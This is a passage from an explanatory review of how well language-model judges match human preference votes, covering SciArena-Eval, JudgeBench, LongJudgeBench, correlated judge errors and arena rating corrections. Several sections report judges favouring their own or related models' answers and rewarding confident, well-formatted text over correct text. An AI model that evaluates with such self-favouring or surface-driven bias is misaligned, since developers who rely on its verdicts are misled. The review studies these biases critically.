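The 400 pairs might also be easier or harder than the test items. Zhao and colleagues drew 100 at random from each discipline, which matches the benchmark's equal split across disciplines, but they don't report agreement on the 2,000 test items. They also asked the original voters to judge pairs again after at least two weeks. The table gives both results by discipline, along with the ceiling calculated from the agreement between two experts.

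| Discipline | Two experts agree | Same expert agrees with earlier vote | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 82% | 94% | 82–90% |
| Healthcare | 87% | 91% | 87–93% |
| Humanities and social sciences | 78% | 96% | 78–87% |
| Engineering | 82% | 93% | 82–90% |
| Average | 82% | 94% | 82–90% |

With 100 pairs in each discipline, the agreement figures have margins of error of 7 or 8 points, so the nine-point difference between healthcare and the humanities could be mostly chance.

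### Noise or taste

The second column of percentages helps to show why experts disagree. If all voters had the same preferences and differed only through random slips, two experts would agree about as often as one expert agrees with their own earlier vote. But two experts agree 82% of the time, while an expert repeats their own earlier vote 94% of the time. Slips therefore explain about 6 of the 18 points of disagreement, and lasting differences between people explain the other 12. In the humanities and social sciences, lasting differences explain 18 of 22 points. These estimates of lasting differences may be somewhat too high, because voters who remember a pair after two weeks will look more consistent than they are.

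Lasting disagreement can come from mistakes as well as taste. A voter who missed a false citation the first time will probably do so again, and an expert who misunderstood the question will go on misunderstanding it.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement. They obtained individual votes on two collections of chatbot answers for which only combined votes had been published. In MultiPref, four people had compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and in HelpSteer2, three to five people had scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs. They counted a pair as divided if people preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this rule, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were divided.

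The researchers sorted samples of these pairs by ten possible causes, and a pair could have more than one.

| Some of the causes | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One request asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and a reader could reasonably want either. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preference and that it is a mistake to treat it as noise. Their evidence is good but indirect, because they assigned the causes of disagreement themselves and agreed on them only moderately (a kappa of 0.59 for one collection and 0.58 for the other). The proportions of causes are probably different for SciArena, because it strips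 out formatting, which often caused disagreement in both collections.

A language model then judged the pairs with a prompt that allowed ties. On MultiPref, it named a winner on 73.1% of the pairs where people agreed on a winner and on 73.8% of the pairs where they were divided. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 64.6% and 57.3%. Naming a winner is reasonable on a benchmark without ties, where a judge gets no credit for declaring one. But a developer who sees only the winners can't tell a near-unanimous preference from an even split.

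In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested models on about 900 questions on which people are known to disagree. The questions came from ten datasets and included moral dilemmas, unsolved scientific problems and matters of taste, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Where a dataset included people's votes, the researchers generally kept only questions on which no answer had more than 70% of the vote. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, first answered the questions, with "debatable" as an option. Another copy of each model then wrote a short argument for each side, and the model judged between the two.

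The models were often neutral when answering but usually picked a winner when comparing the arguments, even though they could call a tie. Radharapu and colleagues take this as a sign that models can't represent human disagreement when they act as judges. But the judges may have been assessing the arguments and found one better written. The prompt asked about qualities such as depth and accuracy, and the researchers saw that judges paid more attention to reasoning and presentation than to the position taken. When the researchers replaced the arguments with one-word answers, GPT-4o became extremely neutral. It is reasonable for a judge to pick the better of two arguments on an open question, but its verdict shouldn't be read as an answer to the question.

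### Predicting one person's vote

If much of the disagreement comes from lasting preferences, a judge with information about each voter's preferences could exceed the ceiling for a judge without it. SciArena's voters agreed with their own earlier votes 94% of the time, so by the same formula, a judge with perfect information could match roughly 94% to 97% of the votes.

In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to build such a judge. They recruited 32 trained annotators, who made 4,200 judgments on which of two chatbot replies was more helpful or more harmless, with "neutral" as a third choice. The annotators then watched replays of their work and explained their reasons aloud. The researchers gave a model one to eight of a person's earlier judgments, in some versions with the spoken reasons, and had it predict that person's verdicts on 60 new pairs.

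Giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight examples with reasons produced the best results, raising its accuracy from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness. The average gains across all 64 combinations of model, type of example and number of examples were only 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness. The best results are probably too optimistic, because the researchers picked the best combination using the same pairs they used to report its accuracy. Some of the gain seems specific to the annotator, since accuracy was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness when the examples came from a different annotator.

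The method did poorly when annotators disagreed with the majority, which is where knowing the individual annotator matters most. Annotators disagreed with the majority on 20% of the harmlessness items and 23% of the helpfulness items. The models predicted their verdicts on these items 37% and 36% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three verdicts. The method also didn't reliably beat the rule of always predicting a person's most frequent verdict. Because He and colleagues didn't ask annotators to judge the same pairs twice, it isn't clear how much of the remaining error comes from the models and how much from people's inconsistency.

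### One standard or several

These findings raise the question of whether a benchmark should have one correct label per item. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* recounts that Aroyo and Welty had already criticized this idea as the "single-truth myth" in 2015.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, develop the objection for automated judges. They distinguish real differences between people from careless errors and from a third problem, which arises when someone finds two options acceptable but has to choose one. Suppose everyone agrees that a comment could reasonably be called toxic or not toxic. If people answer "no" and the judge, which also rates both answers as reasonable, answers "yes", the benchmark still records complete disagreement. The researchers propose letting people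 mark every answer they consider reasonable, or adding an option such as "maybe".

One study tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge that ranked best under the usual comparison with a single label performed 34% worse than the one selected by the study's own method. The size of that gap depends on how the study modeled people's choices between acceptable options, because existing datasets record only the final choice. The result still shows that the kind of label can change which judge a developer picks.

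A single label can also penalize a model for a deliberate policy. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to detect disagreement and used it to find the 50 most divisive questions in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an automated judge. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply with a request or refuse it, and the judge always preferred the answer that complied. They propose testing general ability only on items where people largely agree. This would raise the ceiling but discard many of the questions people ask, including a quarter to two-fifths of the pairs in their own collections.

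Another option is to keep items on which people disagree and score the judge against the share of votes. Wang and colleagues did this on MT-Bench with squared error. If 70% of people prefer A, the ideal judge gives A a probability of 0.7, and a judge that is certain of A scores worse. For their accuracy figures, however, they used only the 1,132 of 1,814 pairs on which all recorded votes agreed. Only 761 MT-Bench pairs have two or more votes, so at least 371 of those 1,132 counted as unanimous because they had a single vote.

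Defenders of a single label can reply that evaluation needs a common standard. A company that wants its chatbot to treat all customers alike can't apply each annotator's own idea of toxicity. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with shopping chatbots. Three people scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the judge's target was their rounded average. Giving the judge the annotators' full written guideline instead of a short rubric improved its agreement on toxicity for all four models tested. For Qwen 3.5 9B, agreement rose from −0.40 to 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

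Part of that improvement came from clearing up basic confusion, since Llama 3.1 8B had been using the toxicity scale partly in reverse. Reversing its scores alone raised its agreement from −0.54 to 0.39. The longer guideline had mixed effects on bias and personalization, so more detailed instructions don't always produce a shared standard.

A common standard is easiest to justify when someone has the authority to set it, as a company does for its own chatbot. Radharapu and colleagues accept that developers will sometimes want a model to take a side on a disputed question, for example to follow local law on alcohol. A common standard is harder to justify for SciArena, where the person who asked the question knows best which answer was more useful. A single vote there is fair evidence of what one researcher needed, but it doesn't establish that the other answer was worse.

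Developers can keep a common label and still show where people disagreed about it by reporting accuracy separately for each level of human agreement, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend. *Beyond correlation* (2024) similarly argued that one overall score can hide a judge's errors when the human labels are uncertain. On the X-rays, models looked slightly better than radiologists at spotting medical devices such as tubes when the labelers had split three to two. When the labelers were nearly or completely unanimous, two leading models scored more than 22 points below the radiologists on F1, which combines missed findings and false alarms, but a single average would have hidden most of that gap.

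In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five annotators agreed on about a quarter of the items. On those items, the judge matched their verdict 93% of the time when it had two options, but only 63% when it had to choose a point on a rating scale. Human disagreement can't explain the lower figure, since the annotators were unanimous on these items.

Nobody can divide SciArena-Eval's items this way yet, because each has only one vote. Two more votes on every item would take 4,000 expert judgments, about a fifth of the number the project had collected by January 2026.

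## What voters reward and what judges reward

o3's score on SciArena-Eval is well below the ceiling, so disagreement among researchers explains only part of its errors. Voters and judges may also value different things. A vote records which answer someone preferred, and people often can't tell which answer is correct. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two drugs are safe to take together can see that a reply is clear and detailed, but may need a pharmacist to find out whether it is right.

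Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, argue that a judge should look first at whether an answer follows the instruction, then at whether it is correct, and only then at its style. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is a better answer than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't address the question. If both answers address the question, the correct one should win, however well written the other is. On hard questions, crowd voters can choose a longer or more plausible answer over the correct one. When they do, a judge that ranks correctness above style loses points on a benchmark made from their votes.

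### How much length and citations affect votes

Researchers can measure the effect of style by adding it to the Bradley–Terry model. For length, the probability that a voter prefers model A's answer becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma z)}}$$

As before, $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the strengths of the two models. The number $z$ is positive when A's answer is longer and negative when it is shorter. The coefficient $\gamma$ is estimated from the votes along with the strengths. If $\gamma$ is 0, length has no effect beyond what the models' strengths explain.

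Researchers usually scale $z$ so that 1 is a typical difference between two answers (one standard deviation). A coefficient of 0.25 then means that when two equally strong models' answers differ in length by one standard deviation, the longer answer wins 56% of the time.

The extra term can change a ranking. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, the plain formula puts it ahead by 0.41. If A's answers are longer by one unit of $z$ and $\gamma$ is 0.25, length accounts for 0.25 of that lead. With answers of equal length, A would win only 54% of the votes. LMArena, the team behind Chatbot Arena, reported in August 2024 that its ranking changed when it controlled for length and formatting.

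Zhao and colleagues estimated coefficients for SciArena and compared them with published figures from Chatbot Arena, Vision Arena (where people ask about images) and Search Arena (where models search the web and cite what they find).

| Feature of the answer | SciArena | Chatbot Arena | Vision Arena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.141 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Number of citations | 0.039 | – | – | 0.209 |
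| Supporting citations | 0.155 | – | – | 0.29 |
| Irrelevant citations | −0.154 | – | – | 0.27 |

The coefficient for answer length is about half as large on SciArena as on the general arenas, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign of more reliable votes. But a preference for longer answers isn't always a bias, since a literature summary that covers more papers is longer and more useful. SciArena's models also get the same instructions and passages, so their answers may differ less in length. If so, the coefficient would be smaller even if voters cared just as much about each extra paragraph.

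Search Arena's users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, so they seem to have treated a citation as a sign of quality without checking it. The researchers who voted in SciArena rewarded supporting citations and penalized irrelevant or contradicting ones, while the number of citations hardly mattered. These figures depend on the accuracy of o4-mini, which classified the citations and was also one of the competing models. They also don't show how the researchers spotted bad citations. Some may have opened the papers, while others may have recognized an irrelevant one from its title.

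A judge on SciArena-Eval gets the citations but not the cited passages, so its position is closer to that of a Search Arena user.

### The reasons SciArena's voters gave

Voters on the public site could also explain their choices. In their note on the site's closure, Zhao and colleagues sorted 985 comments by theme. The most common theme was citation quality (23.4%), followed by completeness and depth (19.1%), directly answering the question (16.3%), and structure and readability (13.2%). Factual accuracy came up in only 5.0% of comments, and a preference for recent work in 4.8%.

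Researchers may care more about accuracy than its low figure suggests. They have a reason to mention it when they notice an error, but in many pairs they may not have noticed one. The accuracy and citation themes also overlap, so a complaint that a cited paper doesn't exist could belong to either.

Comments can reveal the standards that voters consciously apply, but not influences they are unaware of. Few people would write that they chose an answer because it was longer, even if length affected their choice. Commenters may also differ from other voters. There were about four times as many votes as comments, and people who explained their votes may have read the answers more carefully.

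### JudgeBench

Tan and colleagues wanted labels that don't depend on taste, so they began with difficult questions that have known answers, taken from college-level exams, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and programming contests. GPT-4o answered each question several times. They discarded the questions it always got right or always got wrong. For the remaining questions, they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. This produced 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

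Because the same model wrote both answers, their style is similar and a judge can't succeed by recognizing the better model. The pairs are also deliberately hard. Tan and colleagues reasoned that a model that gets a question right only some of the time will also have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones. To avoid pairs in which the "wrong" answer was only misformatted, they also had GPT-4o-mini check each answer and dropped those on which it disagreed with the automatic marking.

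This design could put GPT-4o at a disadvantage as a judge. To test for this, the researchers made another 270 pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's accuracy fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. But GPT-4o also did slightly worse on Claude's pairs (53.9%) than on its own (56.6%), so Claude's pairs may have been harder in general.

A judge sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit if it changes its choice. A judge that tossed a coin each time would be right in both orders on only 25% of pairs. Tan and colleagues instead compare the scores with 50%, so they describe GPT-4o, which scored 50.9% with a simple prompt, as no better than guessing. This is too harsh, because GPT-4o must have given the right verdict well over half the time to score that high.

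By early 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini had reached 80.9%, and the best judge in the 2026 tests by Norman and colleagues scored near the top of the scale. The comparison somewhat favors the newer judge if it didn't have to choose correctly with the two answers shown in both orders.

### Why the two kinds of benchmark rank judges differently

A model more or less has to solve a JudgeBench problem to judge a pair of answers to it. Tan and colleagues asked the judges to answer the questions themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of them and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. The two scores differed more within individual subjects. GPT-4o judged 75% of the mathematics pairs correctly but solved 59% of the problems, while in coding it judged 60% correctly and solved 74%.

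A model can often predict which answer people will prefer without solving the problem, because clarity, politeness and completeness are visible in the text. *JEV-as-a-Judge* tests JEV, a very cheap judge that returns probabilities without writing out any reasoning. JEV came within three points of GPT-6 Astra on ordinary preference pairs but trailed it by 12 points on JudgeBench, where GPT-6 Astra tied for the best score in the study. When human reviewers examined 69 disputed JudgeBench items, they sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one. JEV also trailed by 13.5 points on pairs in which the wrong answer was more elaborately written.

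Even a weak judge can get fairly close to the ceiling on votes. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that a small judge called Kev-4B had an accuracy of 74.4% on MT-Bench and 65.0% on JudgeBench. The ceiling on MT-Bench is 81% to 89%, so Kev-4B achieved roughly 63% to 79% of the possible gain over guessing. On JudgeBench, where a judge could in principle reach 100%, it achieved 30% of the possible gain.

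Conversely, the models that now do best on JudgeBench still can't beat GPT-4's old score on MT-Bench. Being able to solve the problem helps a judge little when both answers are acceptable and the vote depends on taste. JudgeBench therefore suits a developer who needs a judge to check proofs, but predicting what users will like requires votes from similar users.

### Arena's correction for false claims

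Another approach is to correct the ranking that votes produce. In July 2026, Arena (the new name of the company that runs Chatbot Arena) introduced an optional leaderboard setting that does this. *Factuality in the Arena* describes the method. For a random sample of contests, software splits each answer into claims and keeps those that someone could check on the web. For example, it would keep a claim about a programming library's default setting, but not a claim that the president is doing a good job. Search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the contest on factuality, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win.

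Arena then looks for the model strengths that best fit both sets of results. If $L_{\text{votes}}$ measures how badly a set of strengths fits the votes, and $L_{\text{facts}}$ how badly it fits the factuality results, the software minimizes

$$(1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}}$$

plus a small technical term. The weight $w$ is 0.25 unless Arena changes it.

The agents have checked over two million claims and found 87% true in ordinary chats and 89% true in chats with web search. Answers averaged about five checkable claims in ordinary chats and nearly ten with search. That works out to roughly two false claims for every three ordinary answers, and about one per answer with search. Models that did well in votes were only slightly more factual than others. As factuality was given more weight, the scores of OpenAI's and xAI's models held steady or rose, while those of Anthropic's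 and Google's held steady or fell.

The method's weakness is that averaging favors cautious answers. An answer with one safe claim beats an answer with nine true claims and one false claim. If only one of the answers makes checkable claims and they are true, the two answers tie, so a correct answer gains nothing over an evasive one. Arena relies on the votes to keep unhelpful models from rising.

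The correction also replaces some human judgment with that of AI fact-checkers, whose mistakes affect the ranking. It adjusts the models' scores but leaves the votes unchanged, so a judge benchmark made from those votes would still penalize a judge for rejecting a false answer that the voter liked.

### Judges that agree with each other more than with people

Judges also share preferences, which matters because developers often ask several judges and treat their agreement as evidence that the verdict is right. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, using answers in eight Indian languages. In one part of the study, three people and five models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, scored 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday life. The table shows the average correlation between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a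 person.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person | Judge–person as a share of human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Made-up information | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

The correlation between a judge and a person on acceptable language is much lower than the correlation between two people. If judges and people were looking for the same things and differed only through random errors, the two correlations would be about equal, so the judges must share a standard that differs from the human one.

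Task quality, which measures whether an answer meets checkable requirements, is the exception. The judges reached 88% of the human level on it. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that judges diverge from people on subjective criteria but aren't unreliable in general. This fits the results for task quality and language. It fits less well for made-up information, which they class as subjective even though people can usually check whether a statement is true. Agreement on that criterion may be low because neither the people nor the judges checked.

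They were careful to compare judges with individual people. Using the average of all three people instead would have raised the correlation on task quality to 0.519 and made the judges seem to do better than people.

In the study's second part, on comparisons of medical answers, the average kappa was 0.445 between judges but only 0.128 between judges and people. The data don't show how well people agreed with each other on these comparisons, so inconsistent human labels may explain some of the difference.

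In *LLMAdBench*, researchers inserted the same advertisement at four places in a chatbot's answer and asked people and eight leading models which version was better. People preferred the ad late in the answer when it was unlabeled and at the end when it was marked as sponsored. Seven of the eight models preferred the end in both cases, and the eighth preferred it only when the ad was labeled. The researchers converted the choices into scores that add up to 1 across the four places. For labeled ads, the end scored 0.364 based on people's choices and 0.846 based on Claude Opus 4.6's.

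The judges agreed only moderately on individual pairs, with an average kappa of about 0.4. Judges can therefore disagree often and still have similar overall preferences.

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) attributes much of the agreement among judges to surface features such as formatting and a confident tone. In one example, a model wrote a pitch to investors for a Chinese company offering paid after-school tutoring. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave it 9.3, but neither mentioned that China had banned this kind of business in 2021. When the researchers made the judges write down what they knew about the subject before scoring, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini stayed at 9.9.

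Across 100 writing tasks, this procedure reduced the correlation between judges' scores. In one test, it fell from 0.70 to 0.52. Song and colleagues infer that the earlier agreement was shallow. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because each judge also wrote its own scoring criteria, and people using different criteria would agree less too. The study also has no human votes on these answers, so it can't show whether the new scores were closer to what people think.

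### What a panel of judges adds

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much shared errors reduce the value of a panel. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel provides about as much evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. They made ten judges by running five small open models with two prompts each on pairs from RewardBench 2. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

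Stronger models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Their average accuracy was 92%, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. On a set of safety preferences, they averaged 71%, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time.

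Wrong labels may explain part of this correlation, because judges that answer correctly are all marked wrong when the label is wrong. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and each judge independently makes real mistakes on 4% of items. The judges would then have a measured accuracy of about 92%, and the wrong labels alone would produce an error correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation among the small models, but those models made so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels could make little difference.

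The same formula shows what averaging could achieve in the study of Indian languages. The average of $n$ judges correlates with one person about $\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$ times as strongly as a single judge does, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between two judges' scores. For acceptable language, one judge has a correlation of 0.21 with a person, five judges would reach about 0.30, and an unlimited number would reach 0.35. An unlimited panel of people would reach 0.60. Averaging removes the judges' individual quirks but not a preference they all share. Similarly, in *LLMAdBench*, the majority vote of eight judges matched people's choices less often than one small model trained on such choices did.

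### Judges that see the same qualities and choose different winners

Judges that disagree about which answer is better often agree about what each answer is like. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 models compare about 50,000 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner.

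In one case, 19 judges compared two answers about home workouts. All 19 found answer B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found answer A more insightful. But they split 8 to 11 on which was better overall, apparently because they weighted these qualities differently.

To estimate the weights, the researchers used a formula much like the one for style in votes, with 87 attributes in place of length:

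$$P(\text{judge chooses } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 d_1 + \dots + w_{87} d_{87})}}$$

Each $d$ records which answer has more of an attribute, each $w$ is the weight the judge gives that attribute, and $b$ accounts for any general preference for answer A. The weights differed between judges but were similar when estimated from different halves of the data. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

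The high average agreement leaves out many uncertain cases, because Cao and colleagues counted a comparison only if each judge gave the same clear answer in both orders. It also hides disagreement about correctness, where agreement matters most. Judges that chose different winners agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time and on the correctness of the final answer 66.0% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. Different priorities therefore explain disputes about style and detail well, but disputes about correctness often arise because the judges disagree about what is true.

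Existing collections of votes and labels also differ in the qualities of their preferred answers. Among the 17 collections that Cao and colleagues used, these answers tended to be wordier in one and less wordy in another. When the researchers kept each judge's verdicts on individual attributes but fitted new weights to each collection, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Some of the gap between judges and labels therefore comes from how the judges weight the attributes, but most of it remained.

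### Judges and their own answers

Judges may also favor their own answers. In *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (September 2026), Arena reports that models prefer their own answers 70% more often than people prefer those answers. For example, if people chose a model's answer in 40% of contests, the model would choose it in 68%.

A strong model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better, so the comparison with people is important. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, point out that earlier studies mostly used subjective tasks, where it is hard to tell whether a model is biased or its answers are better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, add that people and models may use a rating scale differently, so a judge that gives every model high scores can appear to favor itself.

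Some apparent self-preference is also error. A judge that gets a hard question wrong will often accept the same wrong answer from any model, including itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, estimate that correcting for this kind of confound could reduce the error in measurements of self-preference by 89.6%. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found little or no self-preference when four models revised texts to meet instructions that could be checked. The bias thus seems to matter most where quality is a matter of taste, which is also where developers have the most reason to use a judge.

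A judge's preference for its own answers can extend to related models. Developers often train a new model on answers written by an older one, and Li et al. (2026) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges favor models trained on the judge's own answers or on those of a closely related model. This bias is harder to detect than ordinary self-preference because the new model's name may not reveal the connection.

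The judges on SciArena-Eval also wrote some of the answers, so favoring their own answers would raise some judges' accuracy and lower others'. o3's answers appeared in about 5% of the votes in the first release, and its rating implies that it wins about 73% of contests against an average model. If it always chose its own answer, it would be right on about 73% of those items, which would raise its overall accuracy by less than half a point. Llama 4 Scout's answers appeared in 12% of the votes and would win only about 31% of the time against an average model. Always choosing its own answer could lower its accuracy by about three points, almost half the gap between its accuracy and o3's.

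## How well judges do on long answers

The best published score on SciArena-Eval is still o3's 65.1%, from July 2025. Zhao and colleagues have since added only GPT-5, which they ran at two levels of reasoning effort. The table shows some of their results.

| Judge | Accuracy on SciArena-Eval |
|---|---|
| o3 | 65.1% |
| o4-mini | 64.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.9% |
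| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.2% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57.5% |

These are the latest published scores, and they don't cover any model from 2026. A newer judge wouldn't necessarily do better, since GPT-5 scored slightly below the older o3.

Models that reason at length did a little better than similar models that don't. o4-mini beat GPT-4.1 by 2.9 points, DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 0.7, and GPT-5 gained 2.6 points from the higher effort setting. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves judging. The GPT-5 result is the best evidence because it compares a model with itself. But all three differences are smaller than about 3.5 points, the smallest difference that can be reliably detected with 2,000 items.

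A judge that never read the answers and always picked the model with the higher rating should be right in about 62% of contests, based on the January 2026 ratings and averaged over all pairings of the 23 models in the first release. o3 read both answers and scored 65.1%, only about three points higher. That is a weak result, even though the comparison is somewhat unfair to o3, because the ratings come from the votes and o3 doesn't know which model wrote which answer.

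### LongJudgeBench

LongJudgeBench, which Chen and colleagues released in June 2026, tests judges on answers that average about 9,250 tokens, compared with 94 to 446 in seven earlier judge benchmarks. Its 1,944 items come from six datasets.

| Dataset | Items | Average tokens per answer | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench (research reports in Chinese) | 200 | 18,013 | three experts score each report |
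| RealDeepResearch (reports in Chinese and English) | 640 | 10,131 | two annotators score each report |
| SurGE (surveys of computer science topics) | 82 | 28,758 | two experts rank four surveys |
| WritingPreferenceBench (creative writing) | 526 | 3,509 | trained evaluators prefer one of two texts |
| VerifyBench (worked solutions) | 316 | 3,053 | annotators mark the final answer right or wrong |
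| MA (medical reviews) | 180 | 4,764 | eight graduate students compare two reviews |

Each creative writing and medical pair appears twice, once in each order. Chen and colleagues made RealDeepResearch themselves by giving 40 research tasks to four AI systems, using four prompt styles for each task. One style invited biased reports by adding superficial signs of authority and hidden logical flaws. The annotators scored structure, presentation and bias, but did not check every fact.

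Chen and colleagues tested seven models, one of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of eight judges. Each judge was tested with no aids, with a rubric, with a reference, and with both. Qwen3-Max with a reference scored highest of the 32 combinations, at 67.4%, and the mean was 56.4%.

They describe this mean as only slightly above the 50% that guessing would give. But 50% isn't really the chance level, because a judge also gets no credit for failed verdicts or for calling a tie when people had a preference.

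When the judges had no aids on RealDeepResearch, GPT-4o-mini had the lowest accuracy of the eight, at 35.4%, but the highest rank correlation with the annotators, at 0.35. A rank correlation compares only the order in which two sets of scores place the reports, and is negative when the orders tend to be opposite. GPT-4o-mini probably gave many reports the same score, which lowered its accuracy even though it tended to put the others in the right order.

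Other low scores do reflect bad judgment. When GPT-5.2 ranked the scientific surveys by content, its accuracy was 32.9% and its rank correlation was −0.07. Giving it a rubric lowered these figures to 20.3% and −0.34, meaning it tended to rank better surveys below worse ones.

### When rubrics, references and reasoning help

The next table gives the eight judges' average accuracy in each setting, calculated from the published scores. Chen and colleagues had no suitable references for creative writing.

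| Dataset | No aids | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 54.8% | 70.8% | 62.7% | 70.3% |
| RealDeepResearch | 41.8% | 47.9% | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| SurGE, structure | 54.5% | 61.8% | 60.9% | 48.7% |
| SurGE, content | 58.1% | 49.4% | 54.3% | 53.4% |
| Creative writing | 57.7% | 57.8% | – | – |
| VerifyBench | 54.9% | 54.7% | 81.7% | 78.4% |
| Medical reviews | 51.6% | 47.6% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

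References look like the most useful aid overall. With creative writing left out of every average, they raise accuracy from 52.6% to 58.7%. But most of this gain comes from VerifyBench, where a reference means the judge only has to check whether two answers match, instead of working out whether a solution is correct. On the other datasets, references raise the average by about two points.

Rubrics helped most on DeepResearch Bench, where they also removed most of the differences between judges. GPT-4o-mini rose from 38.3% to 69.0%, and all eight judges ended up between 69% and 72%. The experts had scored these reports on four weighted criteria, such as insight and readability, so a rubric could describe fairly precisely what the experts were looking for. A total based on several criteria also produces fewer ties. Having fewer ties probably explains some of the gain, because the average rank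 correlation rose less, from 0.37 to 0.49.

On survey content and medical insight, rubrics made the judges worse. A list of criteria can't supply the knowledge needed to apply them, and it may draw a judge's attention to things that are easy to check. Detailed criteria also had an uneven effect on shorter answers. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 scored paragraph-length answers with and without such criteria. The criteria raised the correlation between its scores and human ratings from 0.83 to 0.85 on questions from Yahoo! Answers, but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.49 on questions about Wikipedia pages.

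Giving a judge both a reference and a rubric was often no better than giving it only one. On the structure of surveys, Qwen3-Max was 82.1% accurate with a reference but 49.6% accurate with both. Prompts that exceeded the context window may partly explain such drops.

Reasoning didn't reliably help. Qwen3-32B's average accuracy fell from 57.6% without reasoning to 52.5% with it. Reasoning raised its accuracy on RealDeepResearch from 38.0% to 46.4% and on creative writing from 61.1% to 63.8%, but lowered it by 15 points on the structure of surveys and 17 points on their content. Four surveys take up about 115,000 tokens, so perhaps too little space remained for the reasoning.

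### Length and a confident mistake

Longer answers are harder to judge in some datasets but not in others. Chen and colleagues sorted the items in each dataset into four groups by length and tested four of the stronger judges. Accuracy generally fell with length on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench. On DeepResearch Bench, accuracy was higher in the second-shortest group than in the shortest or the longest. Some judges did better on longer texts in creative writing, and there was no clear pattern for the medical reviews.

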